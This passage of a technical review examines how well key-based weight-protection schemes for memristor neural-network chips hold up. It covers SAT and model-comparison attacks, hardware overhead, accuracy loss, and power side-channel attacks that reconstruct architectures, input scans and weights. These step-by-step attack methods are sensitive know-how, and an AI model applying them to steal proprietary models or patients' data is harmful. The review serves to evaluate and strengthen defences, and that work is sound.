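| 1, 1, 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 0 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 100, 101 | 110, 111 | 1 | 100, 101 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 100 | 101 | 0 | 101 |

Each query eliminates half the surviving keys, so three queries are enough. The attack stops when all the surviving keys give the same output for every input. If the last weight were 0, the attack would stop after two queries with both 100 and 101 left, and either key would work.

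When the key is long, there are too many surviving keys to list as this table does. The thief instead uses the solver to find an input that makes two copies of the circuit, each with its own key, produce different outputs. After each query to the chip, the thief adds the condition that both keys must reproduce the chip's answer. These conditions define the set of surviving keys, so the solver doesn't need to list them.

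A SAT solver can need a lot of computation even when the attack uses few queries. Li and colleagues say that a solver cannot attack a whole ReLU network at once, because the network's arithmetic requires equations and inequalities that don't fit the solver's true-or-false form. A chip that rounds everything to 8 bits could in principle be described in that form, but the description would contain every multiplication in the network, so a single layer or crossbar is a much more realistic target.

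Noise can also make the attack fail. If the chip had wrongly returned 1 for the first query in the example, the thief would have discarded the correct key. *Spin-Orbit Torque Devices for Hardware Security* (2019) tested this on small circuits with 32 key gates whose outputs were wrong 1%, 5% or 10% of the time. In 10,000 runs at each setting, a conventional SAT attack was far less capable. But an analogue chip's random errors are weak protection, because the thief can repeat each query and take the majority answer, much as a PUF's error correction does.

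Designers of ordinary circuits can also resist the SAT attack by making each wrong key fail on very few inputs, so that each query rules out few keys. This defence suits neural networks badly, because a network that gives a wrong answer to one input in a million is still useful to a thief. It would defeat the scheme's purpose of making the network inaccurate under a wrong key.

### CiMSAT

CiMSAT, which Wang and colleagues presented at the 2024 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, uses the SAT attack against defences for compute-in-memory chips. It cites complement encoding and the permutation schemes, but that doesn't mean the attack breaks them. Results for one design may not apply to another with a different key arrangement.

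Before 2024, a paper on secure weight mapping could treat SAT attacks as a problem for conventional circuits. Now that CiMSAT exists, anyone who proposes a scheme should say whether the attack's assumptions about access hold for the chip, and run the attack if they do. It matters most which outputs the thief can see, because raw results from one crossbar give the solver a far smaller problem than the final output of a complete network.

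### Comparing the stored weights with a public network

If the owner started from a public network, the thief may not need a working chip or labelled examples. The evidence comes from schemes that disguise weights outside a secure processor. It applies to memristor crossbars only by analogy, though the shuffling is similar.

One of these schemes, ShadowNet, reorders a network's filters and adds random noise to them. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes an attack that removed the noise by exploiting the difference between the noise and weight distributions, even though the noise had about 10,000 times the variance of the weights. The attack then used public models to restore the filters' original order.

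The security claim for ArrowCloak, a later scheme, rested on a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) found that the scheme reused a small set of masking patterns, which left a signal that shuffling didn't change. Using only the public weights and the disguised ones, the paper's attack recovered 99.92–100% of the hidden order in six configurations.

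A large number of possible orders also failed to prevent recovery of shuffled data in language models. KV-Cloak shuffles the intermediate values that a language model keeps about its text, and its designers cite the b! possible orders of b items as a barrier to brute force. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) demonstrates an attack that recovers the text's tokens (words or parts of words) from the shuffled values.

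### What recent memristor schemes report

The newer binary-network scheme by Rajendran and colleagues, which both swaps and flips, would probably resist the accuracy-based attack better than the one that Basak and colleagues broke, because accuracy without the key is close to 10% and gives the attacker much less signal to follow. But Rajendran and colleagues base their security claim on that low accuracy and don't report trying to recover the key. Basak and colleagues left an attack on flipped columns to future work.

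The structure of the new scheme could help an attacker recover the key. The first layer has 784 flip bits and 392 swap bits, which give 2^1176 possible keys. But each pair of rows depends on only two flip bits and one swap bit, so it has eight possible arrangements. An attacker who found a way to score the pairs separately would have 392 × 8 = 3,136 cases to check.

Rahman and Burleson describe their protection as robust, but their simulations measured the circuit's overhead. The RePACK figures given earlier are counts of possible keys.

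Parrini and colleagues offer a method for choosing between a smaller circuit and stronger protection, and they tested their bit-reordering design against attacks. Their abstract doesn't name the attacks, so a reviewer should find out whether any used a working chip or a layer's outputs.

That access could let a thief recover the key. In the earlier example of their scheme, the four partial results were 5, 1, 5 and 4, and the correct total was 39. Of the 24 ways to assign the multipliers 8, 4, 2 and 1, only two give 39, and they differ only in which 5 is multiplied by 2 and which by 1. Testing one more input would normally show which assignment is correct. The same comparison is quick for 8-bit weights, and a thief can repeat it for each group of weights that has its own order.

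### Tests for a reviewer

Karimian's list of things to evaluate includes resistance to an attacker with an oracle, structural leakage, approximate recovery, physical exposure of the key, and the damage that a wrong key does to the output. For a memristor crossbar, a reviewer could ask for the following tests. All but the last can run in software, and the designer knows the true key, so they can easily count how many bits each attack gets right.

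1. Measure accuracy with 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of the key correct, and report the best run at each level as well as the average. This shows how much of the key a thief needs.
2. Give the attacker the stored weights and a stated number of labelled examples. Search for the key one bit at a time and in small blocks, scoring each guess by the network's error as well as its accuracy.
3. Fit all the key bits together with gradients, using several random starting points. Begin with one protected layer and add layers until the fit fails.
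4. Repeat the fit with a working chip as oracle, then try the layer-by-layer attack. Record the queries and time, once with full output scores and once with only the winning class.
5. Assume that the attacker sees one layer's decoded results, and count the cases needed to find each column's or row's part of the key. If the count is small, treat those results as being as sensitive as the key.
6. Run a SAT attack on one crossbar with 8, 16, 32 and 64 key bits, and plot how the time grows. A short run that fails at full size doesn't show that a longer one would.
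7. If the network started from a public model, try to match the stored rows and columns to it. Include any batch-normalisation averages, biases or helper data that the chip stores unencoded.
8. Retrain the stolen weights without recovering the key, and compare the result with a well-tuned network trained from scratch on the same examples. A weak comparison network makes the theft look more valuable than it is.
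9. Repeat the successful attacks on a real chip, averaging repeated queries to reduce noise, and let someone other than the scheme's designer choose the attacks.

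## Measure the overhead and the accuracy lost

A scheme that passes these tests may still be impractical. It can add circuits and memristors, slow the chip down, or make the network less accurate even with the right key. Most papers report only some of these drawbacks, usually as percentages, which are hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

### Choose what to measure and a baseline

| Cost | What to report | Easy to leave out |
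|---|---|---|
| Area | Square micrometres added per crossbar, and the share of the whole chip | The key generator and any tamper-proof memory |
| Power | Energy per inference with the protected weights loaded | Changes in the current through the cells themselves |
| Delay | Extra clock cycles, and any slower settling of signals | The time needed to regenerate the key at each start |
| Key storage | Bits per crossbar and for the whole network | Whether several crossbars share one key |
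| Extra cells | Memristors per weight, with and without protection | Cells filled with fake weights |
| Extra writes | Writes per inference and per start | Writes that hide and restore a PUF's pattern |
| Accuracy | Accuracy with the right key, on a real chip or an analogue model of one | Noise, wire resistance and programming errors |

The baseline should be the chip that the owner would have built without protection, including its way of representing weights, running the same network at the same speed. *A Device Non-Ideality Resilient Approach for Mapping Neural Networks to Crossbar Arrays* (Kazemi, Alessandri and colleagues, 2020) proposes a mapping that needs 2.3 times less area and 7 times less read energy than mappings with two memristors per weight, at comparable training accuracy. If a protection scheme works only with differential mapping, giving up a more efficient mapping can add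 far more area and energy than the protection circuits do.

### The decoders for complement encoding

Zou and colleagues simulated complement encoding with 28-nanometre digital circuits in MNSIM, a program that models memristor chips. They used the same settings as in their accuracy tests: 8-bit weights on 1-bit cells, 256-row crossbars, 16 active rows and 16 ADCs per crossbar or differential pair. The table shows the overhead the decoders add to each simulated system.

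| Network | Area, offset mapping | Area, differential mapping | Power, offset mapping | Power, differential mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.0048% | 0.0011% | 0.0341% | 0.0096% |
| AlexNet | 0.1108% | 0.0246% | 0.0975% | 0.0265% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0197% | 0.0044% | 0.0145% | 0.0039% |

Zou and colleagues attribute the lower figures for differential mapping to its second crossbar, which makes the unprotected system larger. The second crossbar accounts for a factor of two at most, but the area figures differ by a factor of about 4.5. The rest of the difference comes from the decoder, which needs only a sign inverter instead of a subtractor.

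The area overhead for AlexNet is 23 times that for LeNet, even though every crossbar group has the same 16 decoders. The cause must lie in the rest of each simulated system, but the paper doesn't give the absolute areas needed to identify it. None of these percentages is therefore a reliable estimate for a different chip.

The percentages cover the decoders but not the tamper-proof memory that holds the key. Zou and colleagues argue that the decoders add no delay, because each one keeps pace with its ADC.

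### Why the rival schemes need more area

Zou and colleagues also compared complement encoding with three shuffling schemes. The table shows each scheme's added area, power and key storage as a multiple of the figure for complement encoding.

| Scheme | Circuit added to each crossbar group | Area, offset | Area, differential | Power, offset | Power, differential | Key storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
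| Complement encoding | 16 decoders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden row links | 32 multiplexers and 16 demultiplexers, all 16-way | – | 64.8 | – | 64.8 | 1.43 |
| Shuffled column blocks | One 16-way multiplexer and one 16-way demultiplexer, 128 bits wide | 18 | 43.2 | 18 | 43.2 | 1.02 |
| SRAM array | 256 × 256 SRAM cells | 6,417 | 3,439 | 408 | 980 | 0.96 |

The multiplexers account for most of the difference. Choosing one of 16 signals takes 15 two-way switches per bit. At 8 bits per signal, the row-link scheme needs 48 × 15 × 8 = 5,760 switches, and the column-block scheme needs 2 × 15 × 128 = 3,840. The 16 decoders need 16 × 8 = 128, plus their inverters or subtractors. The two schemes' ratios to the decoders are therefore at most 45 and 30, somewhat below the published 64.8 and 43.2. The first ratio is 1.5 times the second in both sets of figures.

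That match also shows two choices Zou and colleagues made when they re-implemented the rivals. They sized the row-link circuit for eight bits per line, although their own original design sent a single analogue voltage along each line. One analogue switch per line would need fewer but larger transistors. They also widened the column-block circuit from 8 bits to 128, because its designers had not considered the width. This is reasonable if all 16 signals in a block have to move together. A circuit that sent them one after another would be slower but about a sixteenth of the size, which would cut the ratios from 18 and 43.2 to 1.1 and 2.7.

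The power ratios for the multiplexer schemes equal the area ratios to the last digit, so Zou and colleagues probably derived both from the same count of circuit elements, without simulating how often each element switches.

The SRAM ratios need even more care because at least one of the two area figures doesn't fit the stated setting. The array is the same under both mappings, and the column-block figures imply that the offset decoder is 2.4 times as large as the differential one (43.2 ÷ 18). The SRAM scheme's ratios should therefore be 2.4 times higher under differential mapping. The power ratio is, but the area ratio falls by almost half. With six transistors per cell, the array has 393,216 transistors, or 24,576 for each decoder. A decoder with an 8-bit subtractor takes a few hundred, so the cells alone would explain a ratio of around 100. The SRAM array is clearly much larger than the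 decoders, but "thousands of times" is not a safe figure to repeat.

The schemes need similar amounts of key storage. The row-link scheme needs 3,072 bits, the column-block scheme 2,176 and the SRAM array 2,048. The ratios imply about 2,140 bits for complement encoding, of which 2,048 store one bit per column per block, for 256 columns and eight blocks. Zou and colleagues let all the crossbars in a processing element share keys in the competing schemes, so a design with separate keys would need several times as much storage.

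### How the setting changes a ratio

The area advantage of TDPP, a later shuffling scheme, depends heavily on the chip configuration. Zou and colleagues report that its added area is up to 1,218 times smaller than that of earlier schemes. That maximum is relative to the column-block scheme, on a chip with 1-bit cells, two active rows and 100 tiles. With 8-bit cells, 128 active rows and 20 tiles, TDPP's added area is only 8.5 times smaller than that of the column-block scheme.

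Much of the larger figure comes from comparing one Benes network for the whole chip with a separate circuit for every pair of crossbars. If TDPP has a network in each tile instead, the advantage ranges from about 178 down to 2.4, even though that version uses small, low-overhead 4-line networks.

Zou and colleagues estimate that the single network adds less than 0.16% to the crossbars' area and 0.26% to their power, with 8-bit cells and logic at 32 nanometres. The area figure seems low. A 256-line Benes network that moves all eight bits at once contains 1,920 × 2 × 8 = 30,720 one-bit selectors. On a chip with 20 tiles, the memristor cells occupy about 608,000 square micrometres at the paper's cell size of 0.029 square micrometres. If the baseline is the cells alone, a 0.16% overhead allows 0.03 square micrometres per selector. That is about the size of one memristor cell with its single transistor,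 but a selector needs several transistors. Either the baseline also includes larger parts such as the converters, or the estimate is too small.

### What the other schemes report

Peking University says in its announcement of RePACK that the scheme has low hardware overhead and adds no clock cycles, but it gives no percentage. RRAM-Info reports both an overhead and a speedup of 1.33 to 4.38 times for OmniGuard, and links the speedup to the AES engine for off-chip weights. Adding protection wouldn't normally make a chip faster, so the speedup is presumably relative to another protected design.

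| Scheme | Reported cost | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 3% area, 5% energy | Resistive RAM accelerator; RRAM-Info names no crossbar size or process |
| Keyed permutor (Rahman and Burleson) | 2.34% more transistors, 5.5% more delay, 9.8% more power | Circuit simulation of a 256 × 128 array at 45 nanometres |
| Reordered bits (Parrini and colleagues) | Less than 3% area | Ferroelectric PUF and shift registers; cost varies with the chosen level of security |
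| RePACK (Yue and colleagues) | No extra clock cycles, no percentage | Fabricated 40-nanometre resistive RAM chip |
| XOR encoding (Secure-RRAM) | Twice the cells of offset mapping | Fabricated 40-nanometre chip with 16 kilobits |
| Sign, value and analogue keys (Chen and colleagues) | 3.20 trillion operations per second per watt with protection on | Measured on a 28-nanometre chip, 64 × 32 matrix |

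The percentage overhead in Rahman and Burleson's transistor count depends on the baseline. In an array with 128 columns and one transistor per cell, 2.34% equals three extra transistors per row. The same three transistors would add 30% to an array with ten columns. If the baseline included the ADCs, the percentage would fall.

Estimates of the overhead from doubling the cells also differ. *Embedding Security into Ferroelectric FET Array via In-Situ Memory Operation* (2023) calls the overhead of its XOR scheme negligible, while Ovy and colleagues put the area penalty of the same design at 100%. The lower estimate is consistent with counting only the extra logic around the array, while the higher one includes the array. For a large network the array matters more, because each added weight needs its own extra cells. At 0.029 square micrometres per cell, doubling the cells in two 256 × 256 crossbars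 adds about 3,800 square micrometres, more than the 3,090 that Ovy and colleagues cite for a complete AES engine. The AES engine doesn't grow with the network, but it can't keep the weights encrypted during multiplication.

With multi-level cells, XOR encoding needs more than "twice the cells". On a chip with 4-bit cells, a 4-bit weight needs one memristor under offset mapping but would need eight under XOR encoding.

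Chen and colleagues provide the best measurement of a working protected chip, but they don't compare it with an unprotected version, so the overhead of the protection itself remains unknown. Their reported thousandfold power saving is relative to conventional digital hardware, and most of it probably comes from computing in memory.

These percentages can't be compared directly, but complement encoding and TDPP can be compared indirectly because Zou and colleagues re-implemented rival schemes for both papers. With 1-bit cells and 16 active rows, TDPP with a network in each tile takes about 53 times less area than the column-block scheme, and complement encoding takes 43.2 times less under differential mapping. The two therefore have roughly equal area overhead, allowing for the papers' different processes and the fact that only the TDPP figure includes key storage. Neither figure includes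 countermeasures against power analysis.

### How complementing a column raises its current

The published accuracy figures for complement encoding with the right key are based on the assumption that decoding is exact. Decoding is exact in digital arithmetic, but here the decoder receives the ADC's measurement of a current, and complementing the cells changes that current.

Suppose one cell in ten holds a 1. This is plausible under differential mapping, because most trained weights are small and their upper bits are mostly 0. With 16 active rows and all inputs on, a column then has an average of 1.6 conducting cells. Complementing the column raises this to 14.4 and makes the current nine times as high. If half the columns are encoded, the average across the crossbar rises fivefold, from 1.6 to 8 conducting cells per column.

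The decoder percentages don't include any rise in the cells' power use. If the cells originally used 1% of the chip's power, a fivefold rise would add 4% to the chip's total, about 150 times the highest published figure for differential mapping. On the chip that Chen and colleagues measured, the memristors and ADCs together used over 99% of the energy for a multiplication, so an owner's measurements should include the analogue side.

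Higher current also makes the reading less accurate. *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2020) models the resistance of the drivers, the row and column wires, and the sensing circuit. Each resistance drops some of the voltage meant for the cells, so the column delivers less current than it should, and this loss grows with the current.

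As a simple estimate, suppose each conducting cell has a resistance of 10,000 ohms and shares 256 ohms of wire with the other conducting cells in its column. A column with n conducting cells then delivers n / (1 + 0.0256n) units of current instead of n. The table compares a pair of columns before and after complementing.

| | Conducting cells, positive and negative | Currents delivered | Difference | Result after decoding and rounding |
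|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 and 1 | 2.79 and 0.98 | 1.81 | 2 |
| Complemented | 13 and 15 | 9.75 and 10.84 | −1.08 | 1 |

The correct answer is 2. The decoder reverses the sign correctly, but the wire has already reduced the number. A designer could compensate by giving encoded columns a larger scale factor, but a thief who found those factors in unprotected memory would know which columns were encoded.

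Complementing also increases random variation. In the plain pair, an average of 3.2 conducting cells add noise to the difference. If each cell's current varies independently by 5%, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.09 units, and rounding removes almost all of it. After complementing, an average of 28.8 cells add noise, the standard deviation rises to 0.27 units, and about 6% of readings round to the wrong number.

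Complementing may also require a higher-resolution ADC. A 3-bit ADC can handle totals up to 7. If a chip converts the two columns of a pair separately, the plain column would exceed 7 in only about 6 readings in 100,000, but the complemented column would almost always exceed it. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (2021) argues that covering every possible total is too conservative for neural networks and leads to smaller arrays or more expensive ADCs than necessary. A designer who covers fewer totals saves money on a plain chip but loses some of that saving by complementing.

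The same paper recommends storing small weights as differential pairs of low conductances, because most weights are small and many analogue errors grow with conductance. Complementing instead gives the most common weights two high conductances. Swapping the two cells of each pair, as suggested earlier, avoids this.

Offset mapping largely avoids the rise in current, because about half of its bits are 1s before and after complementing. However, it is vulnerable to errors in the spare column of 1s that measures the sum of the inputs. With 8-bit weights and an offset of 128, the chip subtracts 128 times this sum from a plain column's total. For an encoded column, the two corrections combine to add 127 times the sum. An error e in the sum therefore shifts plain results by −128e and encoded ones by +127e. In a network's last layer, these opposite shifts can change which class scores highest, whereas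 an equal shift in every score would not. Adding up the inputs digitally avoids the error but requires an adder.

### Evidence on accuracy with the right key

No one appears to have published the accuracy of a complement-encoded network with the right key on analogue hardware, or in a simulation that includes wire resistance and cell noise. In the TDPP paper, Zou and colleagues say that they ignored device imperfections and wire resistance. They expect such effects to make it harder to find a key one part at a time. That may be true, but the effects could also reduce accuracy for the owner.

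Shuffling leaves the ideal totals unchanged, but it changes the length of wire between cells and the readout, and which rows the chip reads together. In Rahman and Burleson's simulation, which modeled the wires, the protected columns produced 8.8% less current than the unprotected ones, so a total of 39 would read as about 35.6. The chip can correct this with one scale factor if every column loses the same share, but not if the loss depends on the inputs or the key. Because they used preset weights, they couldn't test how much this matters to a trained network.

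Measurements on real devices are closer to what an owner needs, but they concern other schemes. Chen and colleagues measured multiplications on their chip with correct and random keys, and found much larger errors with the random ones. To reduce the accuracy lost to imperfect devices, they trained the network with simulated device noise, then continued training on the chip while loading the network layer by layer. They also restricted value encryption to combinations of conductance and gate voltage where the key greatly changes the current. This restriction may leave fewer conductance levels for the weights, which an area percentage does not measure.

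*Guarder*, a keyed resistive RAM design with three transistors and two memristors per cell, also uses training to reduce the effect of random programming errors. The same training makes the network work on authorised chips and fail on others. The reported loss of accuracy on authorised chips is negligible for image classification, segmentation and image generation. This is encouraging for schemes that train the network to work with the protection, but it may not apply to complement encoding and shuffling, which usually start from a trained network.

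Ovy and colleagues tested encryption on multi-bit cells by storing two bits in each of 48 ferroelectric transistors. Three cells (6.25%) ended up at the wrong level. Three decrypted values were also wrong, though not all of them came from those cells. The encryption worked as intended, and they blame the errors on using a single programming pulse without write-verify and on the narrow range of voltages available for four levels.

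XOR decryption can make a small read error larger. Suppose a cell should hold level 1 (01) but reads as level 2 (10), an error of one level. With the key 01, the chip decrypts the value to 3 (11) instead of 0 (00), an error of three levels. Complementing both bits avoids this because neighbouring levels remain neighbours. A designer who uses different key bits for the two bits of a cell should therefore measure errors in the decrypted weights as well as in the stored levels.

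A fair test would run the same network and images on the unprotected and protected designs, with the same programming errors, wire resistance and ADCs. The designer should repeat it with several random keys, because each key encodes or moves different columns, and report the worst result as well as the average. Counting the images that the two designs classify differently is more sensitive than comparing their accuracy, because one newly misclassified image can cancel out one newly corrected image. If retraining recovers the lost accuracy, the designer should include it in the overhead and check whether each chip and each new key needs separate retraining.

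## Check what a running chip leaks

A chip's supply current changes with the numbers it processes, so an attacker who can measure that current can learn about the network's weights without reading any memory cells. The usual method is to put a small resistor in the supply line and record the voltage across it. The resulting power trace shows how much power the chip uses from moment to moment. Physical access isn't always necessary. In their survey, Sorrentino and colleagues cite an automated remote power attack on an off-the-shelf Nvidia accelerator, although that is a digital design.

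### Why the supply current depends on weights and inputs

The crossbar draws a current that depends on both its inputs and its weights. Adding up the currents of all the columns gives

I = Σ_i V_i Σ_j c_ij

so each row contributes its input voltage times the sum of its conductances. In the 4 × 4 matrix from the shuffling examples, the rows add up to 26, 25, 26 and 43. With inputs of 2, 1, 3 and 4, the total is 52 + 25 + 78 + 172 = 327. An attacker who switches on only the fourth row measures 43, but can't tell from this that the row contains 5, 13, 10 and 15.

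The ADCs can reveal each column's total, because each ADC converts its columns one after another. *TraceFormer* (Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz and colleagues, 2025) explains the leak for oscillator-based ADCs, which turn a column's signal into pulses and count them. If such an ADC counts 100 pulses for a total of 0 and one more for each unit, it counts 112 for a total of 12 and 139 for a total of 39. More pulses make more transistors switch, which uses more energy. A successive-approximation ADC finds the total by switching capacitors in a binary search, and the energy this takes also depends on the total.

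Simulations give conflicting results on how much the array leaks by itself. In *Power Side-Channel Analysis and Mitigation for Neural Network Accelerators*, Sapui and Tahoori (2024) detected no leakage from a memristor crossbar in a million traces, but detected leakage from its ADCs within 7,000. Sapui argues in a later dissertation, however, that in analogue designs the array's current is larger than that of ordinary digital switching and lasts for the whole multiplication. A designer should therefore test both the array and the ADCs.

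Random noise offers limited protection because the weights stay the same between runs. An attacker can repeat an input N times and average the traces, which reduces independent noise by a factor of √N, or 100 for 10,000 repetitions.

### Working out the architecture

The simulated attack in *Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* relies mostly on timing. The attacker knows the crossbar size and the type and number of ADCs, chooses the inputs, and measures each tile's power separately. On a real chip, that would mean probing the tiles' power lines or using a fine electromagnetic probe. The attack goes as follows:

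1. Group the tiles that start at the same time. Each group is one layer.
2. Count each layer's multiplications for one picture. A fully connected layer performs one, and a convolutional layer performs one for every position of its filters.
3. Count the conversions in each tile to find out how many columns the layer uses.
4. Compare the tiles' average power to estimate how many rows the layer uses, and from that the size of its filters.

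The unknown network used 23 tiles, and the first two steps showed that it had two convolutional and three fully connected layers. In a full 128-column tile, each ADC made 16 conversions. In some tiles of the first fully connected layer, each ADC made only 12, so the layer was three full tiles and 96 columns wide. Each weight took four columns, so the layer had (3 × 128 + 96) / 4 = 120 outputs.

The power estimate in the fourth step can be rough because few filter sizes are possible. The second convolutional layer had six input channels and needed between 129 and 256 rows. A 5 × 5 filter needs 6 × 25 = 150 rows and a 6 × 6 filter needs 216, but designers rarely use even sizes, so the filter was probably 5 × 5. The attack correctly recovered the whole network, which was LeNet.

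Counting the columns this way needs good equipment. At ten billion samples a second, the count was still correct with noise of 2 milliwatts (one standard deviation). At 500 million samples a second, 1 milliwatt of noise made the count fail on the fully connected layers, which run only once per image.

Encoding and shuffling don't change this timing. Zou and colleagues add fake columns to small matrices, which would hide the column count as long as the ADCs convert the fake columns too.

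### Reconstructing the inputs

An attacker may want the data that a chip is processing, such as a patient's scan. In *PowerGAN*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) simulated a resistive RAM chip that marks tumours in brain scans. As the first layer's filters move across a scan, each position produces a separate burst of power. The chip feeds in each pixel's eight bits one at a time. The attacker multiplies the power for each bit by that bit's place value, from 1 to 128, and adds the results for each position. The sums already resemble the scan when arranged as a picture.

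Wang and colleagues then cleaned up the result with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images. The attacker trains it by running other scans through the chip and recording its power use. Noise with a standard deviation of 20% of the strongest signal hid the brain almost completely in the raw power picture, but the trained network still restored the tumour and the main structures. The network also added or left out some of the brain's folds, so a convincing detail in the reconstruction may not have been in the scan.

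In *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro*, Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026) carried out the first attack to use measured traces from an analogue in-memory computing chip. They ran the first layer of VGG-16 on a brain scan and measured two of the chip's supply lines through 10-ohm resistors. They then took the strongest signal for each input bit and combined the eight bits of each pixel as above. The attack needed no trained attack model and no knowledge of the weights.

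The reconstructed images had similarities of 0.68 and 0.71 to the original, where 1 means identical. Knowing exactly how many input bits were on at each position would have raised the similarity to only 0.92, because each position mixes a 3 × 3 group of pixels.

The chip stored its weights in SRAM rather than memristors and added up the results as charge on capacitors, so the signal strength on a memristor chip could be quite different. But more active inputs increase the current in both designs, so the result is good evidence that a memristor chip could reveal its inputs. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues did not try to recover weights.

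Secure weight mapping does not protect against this attack. Shuffling the rows, for example, leaves the array's total current unchanged, because each input is still applied to the same conductances.

### Reading the weights

Goudzwaard recovered the weights of the 32 × 4 resistive RAM design from the power use of its oscillator-based ADCs. The weights were ternary (−1, 0 or 1). The attack first profiles each row to learn how many of each value it contains, then applies different patterns to find the value at each position. For example, if the first stage showed that a row contained two 1s, a 0 and a −1, the second would have to choose between 12 possible orders. Three values are much easier to tell apart than 16 or 256, and a full-size crossbar has many more columns to separate.

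Siyadatzadeh and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, to work out an ADC's 8-bit output from its power trace. The transformer was 93% accurate, compared with 64–84% for five other types of network. To get the weights, the attacker would switch on one row at a time, so that each column's total is a single weight.

They tested only the first of these two steps on hardware, and without a crossbar. A programmable chip contained the ADC's counter, and a microcontroller supplied the pulses that would normally come from the oscillator. The traces therefore had no interference from an array or from other ADCs. In the crossbar that Zou and colleagues simulated, 16 ADCs convert at once, and an attacker who measures their shared supply sees their combined power draw.

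An accuracy of 93% would also leave about 4,600 errors in a 256 × 256 array with one 8-bit weight per cell. If the 93% is for single bits and the errors are independent, only 56% of the 8-bit values would be entirely correct. Repeating the measurements would remove random errors, but not mistakes that the transformer makes every time.

An attacker can switch on a single row in the first layer with a picture that has one bright pixel. In deeper layers, the attacker would need a test command that sets the inputs directly.

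### How hard it is to recover a whole network

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) argue in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that getting all the layers is much harder than these experiments might suggest. They simulated correlation power analysis, a standard attack on encryption. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how the chip's power use should change from one input to the next. The value whose predictions best match the power traces is probably correct.

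The simulated attacker knew the network's structure and had noise-free traces. The table shows how many traces the attacker needed to make a copy as accurate as the original and, for comparison, how many it takes to recover an AES key.

| Target | Layers | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES key | – | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

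A copy can be useful without every weight being exact. For the small classifier, 5,000 traces were enough to match its accuracy, though even 150,000 didn't recover all its weights exactly. Adding a little noise raised the number of traces needed about a hundredfold. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in earlier measurements of a real graphics processor. With that much noise, 12.24 million traces recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, and 1.74% in the second.

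These results are for digital processors using 16-bit floating-point numbers, and only some of the difficulties apply to crossbars. One difficulty is that rounding removes small differences as a digital processor's running total of products grows, so two neighbouring weight values can produce the same result. A crossbar has no running total when only one row is on, but with many rows on, an ADC's rounding could still hide a small weight. Qaiss and colleagues say that networks using integers may be easier to attack, but they leave that question open.

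The network itself also makes the attack harder in two ways. Inputs vary less in deeper layers, so the attacker has less to compare. If an input is always zero, its row never carries a current and its weights stay hidden, although those weights don't affect the network's answers either.

A memristor chip's first layer may therefore be easier to read than the floating-point results suggest, but there is no good reason to expect the same of its deep layers. Nobody appears to have measured the noise an attacker would face on a complete memristor accelerator.

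Recovering only some of a network's layers is still useful to a thief. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer labelled images they needed to get within 1.1 percentage points of the original network's accuracy.

### What secure weight mapping changes

How well a mapping scheme resists power analysis depends on where the chip undoes the mapping. If it does so before the ADC, the ADC processes the true totals and its power use can reveal them. No one appears to have tested this on a protected crossbar, but it follows from how the schemes work.

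| Scheme | Where the chip undoes it | What the ADC's power can reveal | Where the key might leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement encoding | After the ADC | Encoded weights | Decoder |
| XOR encoding | At the crossbar's inputs | True weights | Circuit that selects the rows |
| Shuffled rows | At the crossbar's inputs | True weights for each chosen input | Circuit that reorders the inputs |
| Shuffled columns | After the ADC | True weights in the stored column order | Circuit that reorders the outputs |
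| Reordered bits | After the ADC | Each weight's bits in their stored order | Shift registers |

With XOR encoding, an attacker who switches on one input doesn't need to know which cell of each pair is real, because the chip sends the input to the right one. Shuffled rows have the same weakness. In the shuffled 4 × 4 matrix, inputs of 0, 1, 0 and 0 make the chip drive the last row, which holds the original second row. The ADCs then convert 1, 12, 4 and 8, which are the second input's true weights in a different column order.

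Complement encoding does better at this point, because the ADC's power use reveals only the encoded weights, which is what an attacker would get by reading the cells without the key. The decoder is then the obvious target. Suppose an attacker knows that a column contains 12, 3 and 8, and wants to find its key bit. Inputs of 3, 1 and 2 give a raw total of 55. If the column is plain, the decoder outputs 55, which is 110111 in binary and has five 1s. If the column is encoded, the decoder outputs 90 − 55 = 35, which is 100011 and has three 1s.

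A register that starts at zero flips one bit for each 1 it receives, so the two outputs use different amounts of energy. For many inputs, the attacker predicts the energy use under each value of a key bit, then keeps the value that fits the traces better. For 256 columns with eight blocks each, the attacker compares 4,096 sets of predictions. Sixteen decoders run at the same time and partly mask one another, but the key never changes, so the attacker can keep collecting traces.

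Under differential mapping, column currents may leak the key even before they reach the decoder. In the earlier example, complementing both cells of each pair raised a column's current ninefold, so an attacker who can measure columns separately could identify the encoded ones by their current alone. Swapping the two cells of each pair instead avoids this.

Side channels could also help an attacker recover the key layer by layer, which depends on finding the point where a neuron switches on. Qaiss and colleagues cite a 2026 attack by Coqueret and colleagues that uses electromagnetic emissions to detect whether individual neurons are on. Lillis and colleagues note that tests of encryption schemes for memristor chips did not cover side channels.

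### Reducing the leakage

One remedy is current flattening, in which an extra circuit evens out the supply current so that it no longer reveals what the ADC is doing. Goudzwaard found that this protected the oscillator-based ADC but used a lot of energy. Goudzwaard's second design uses a memristor PUF to imitate the current that the ADC would draw for other results. It uses much less energy than flattening, but still a significant amount.

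If the PUF's false current is the same every time, an attacker can't remove it by averaging, as they could with random noise. But an attacker who can program known weights into the same chip might learn the pattern and subtract it.

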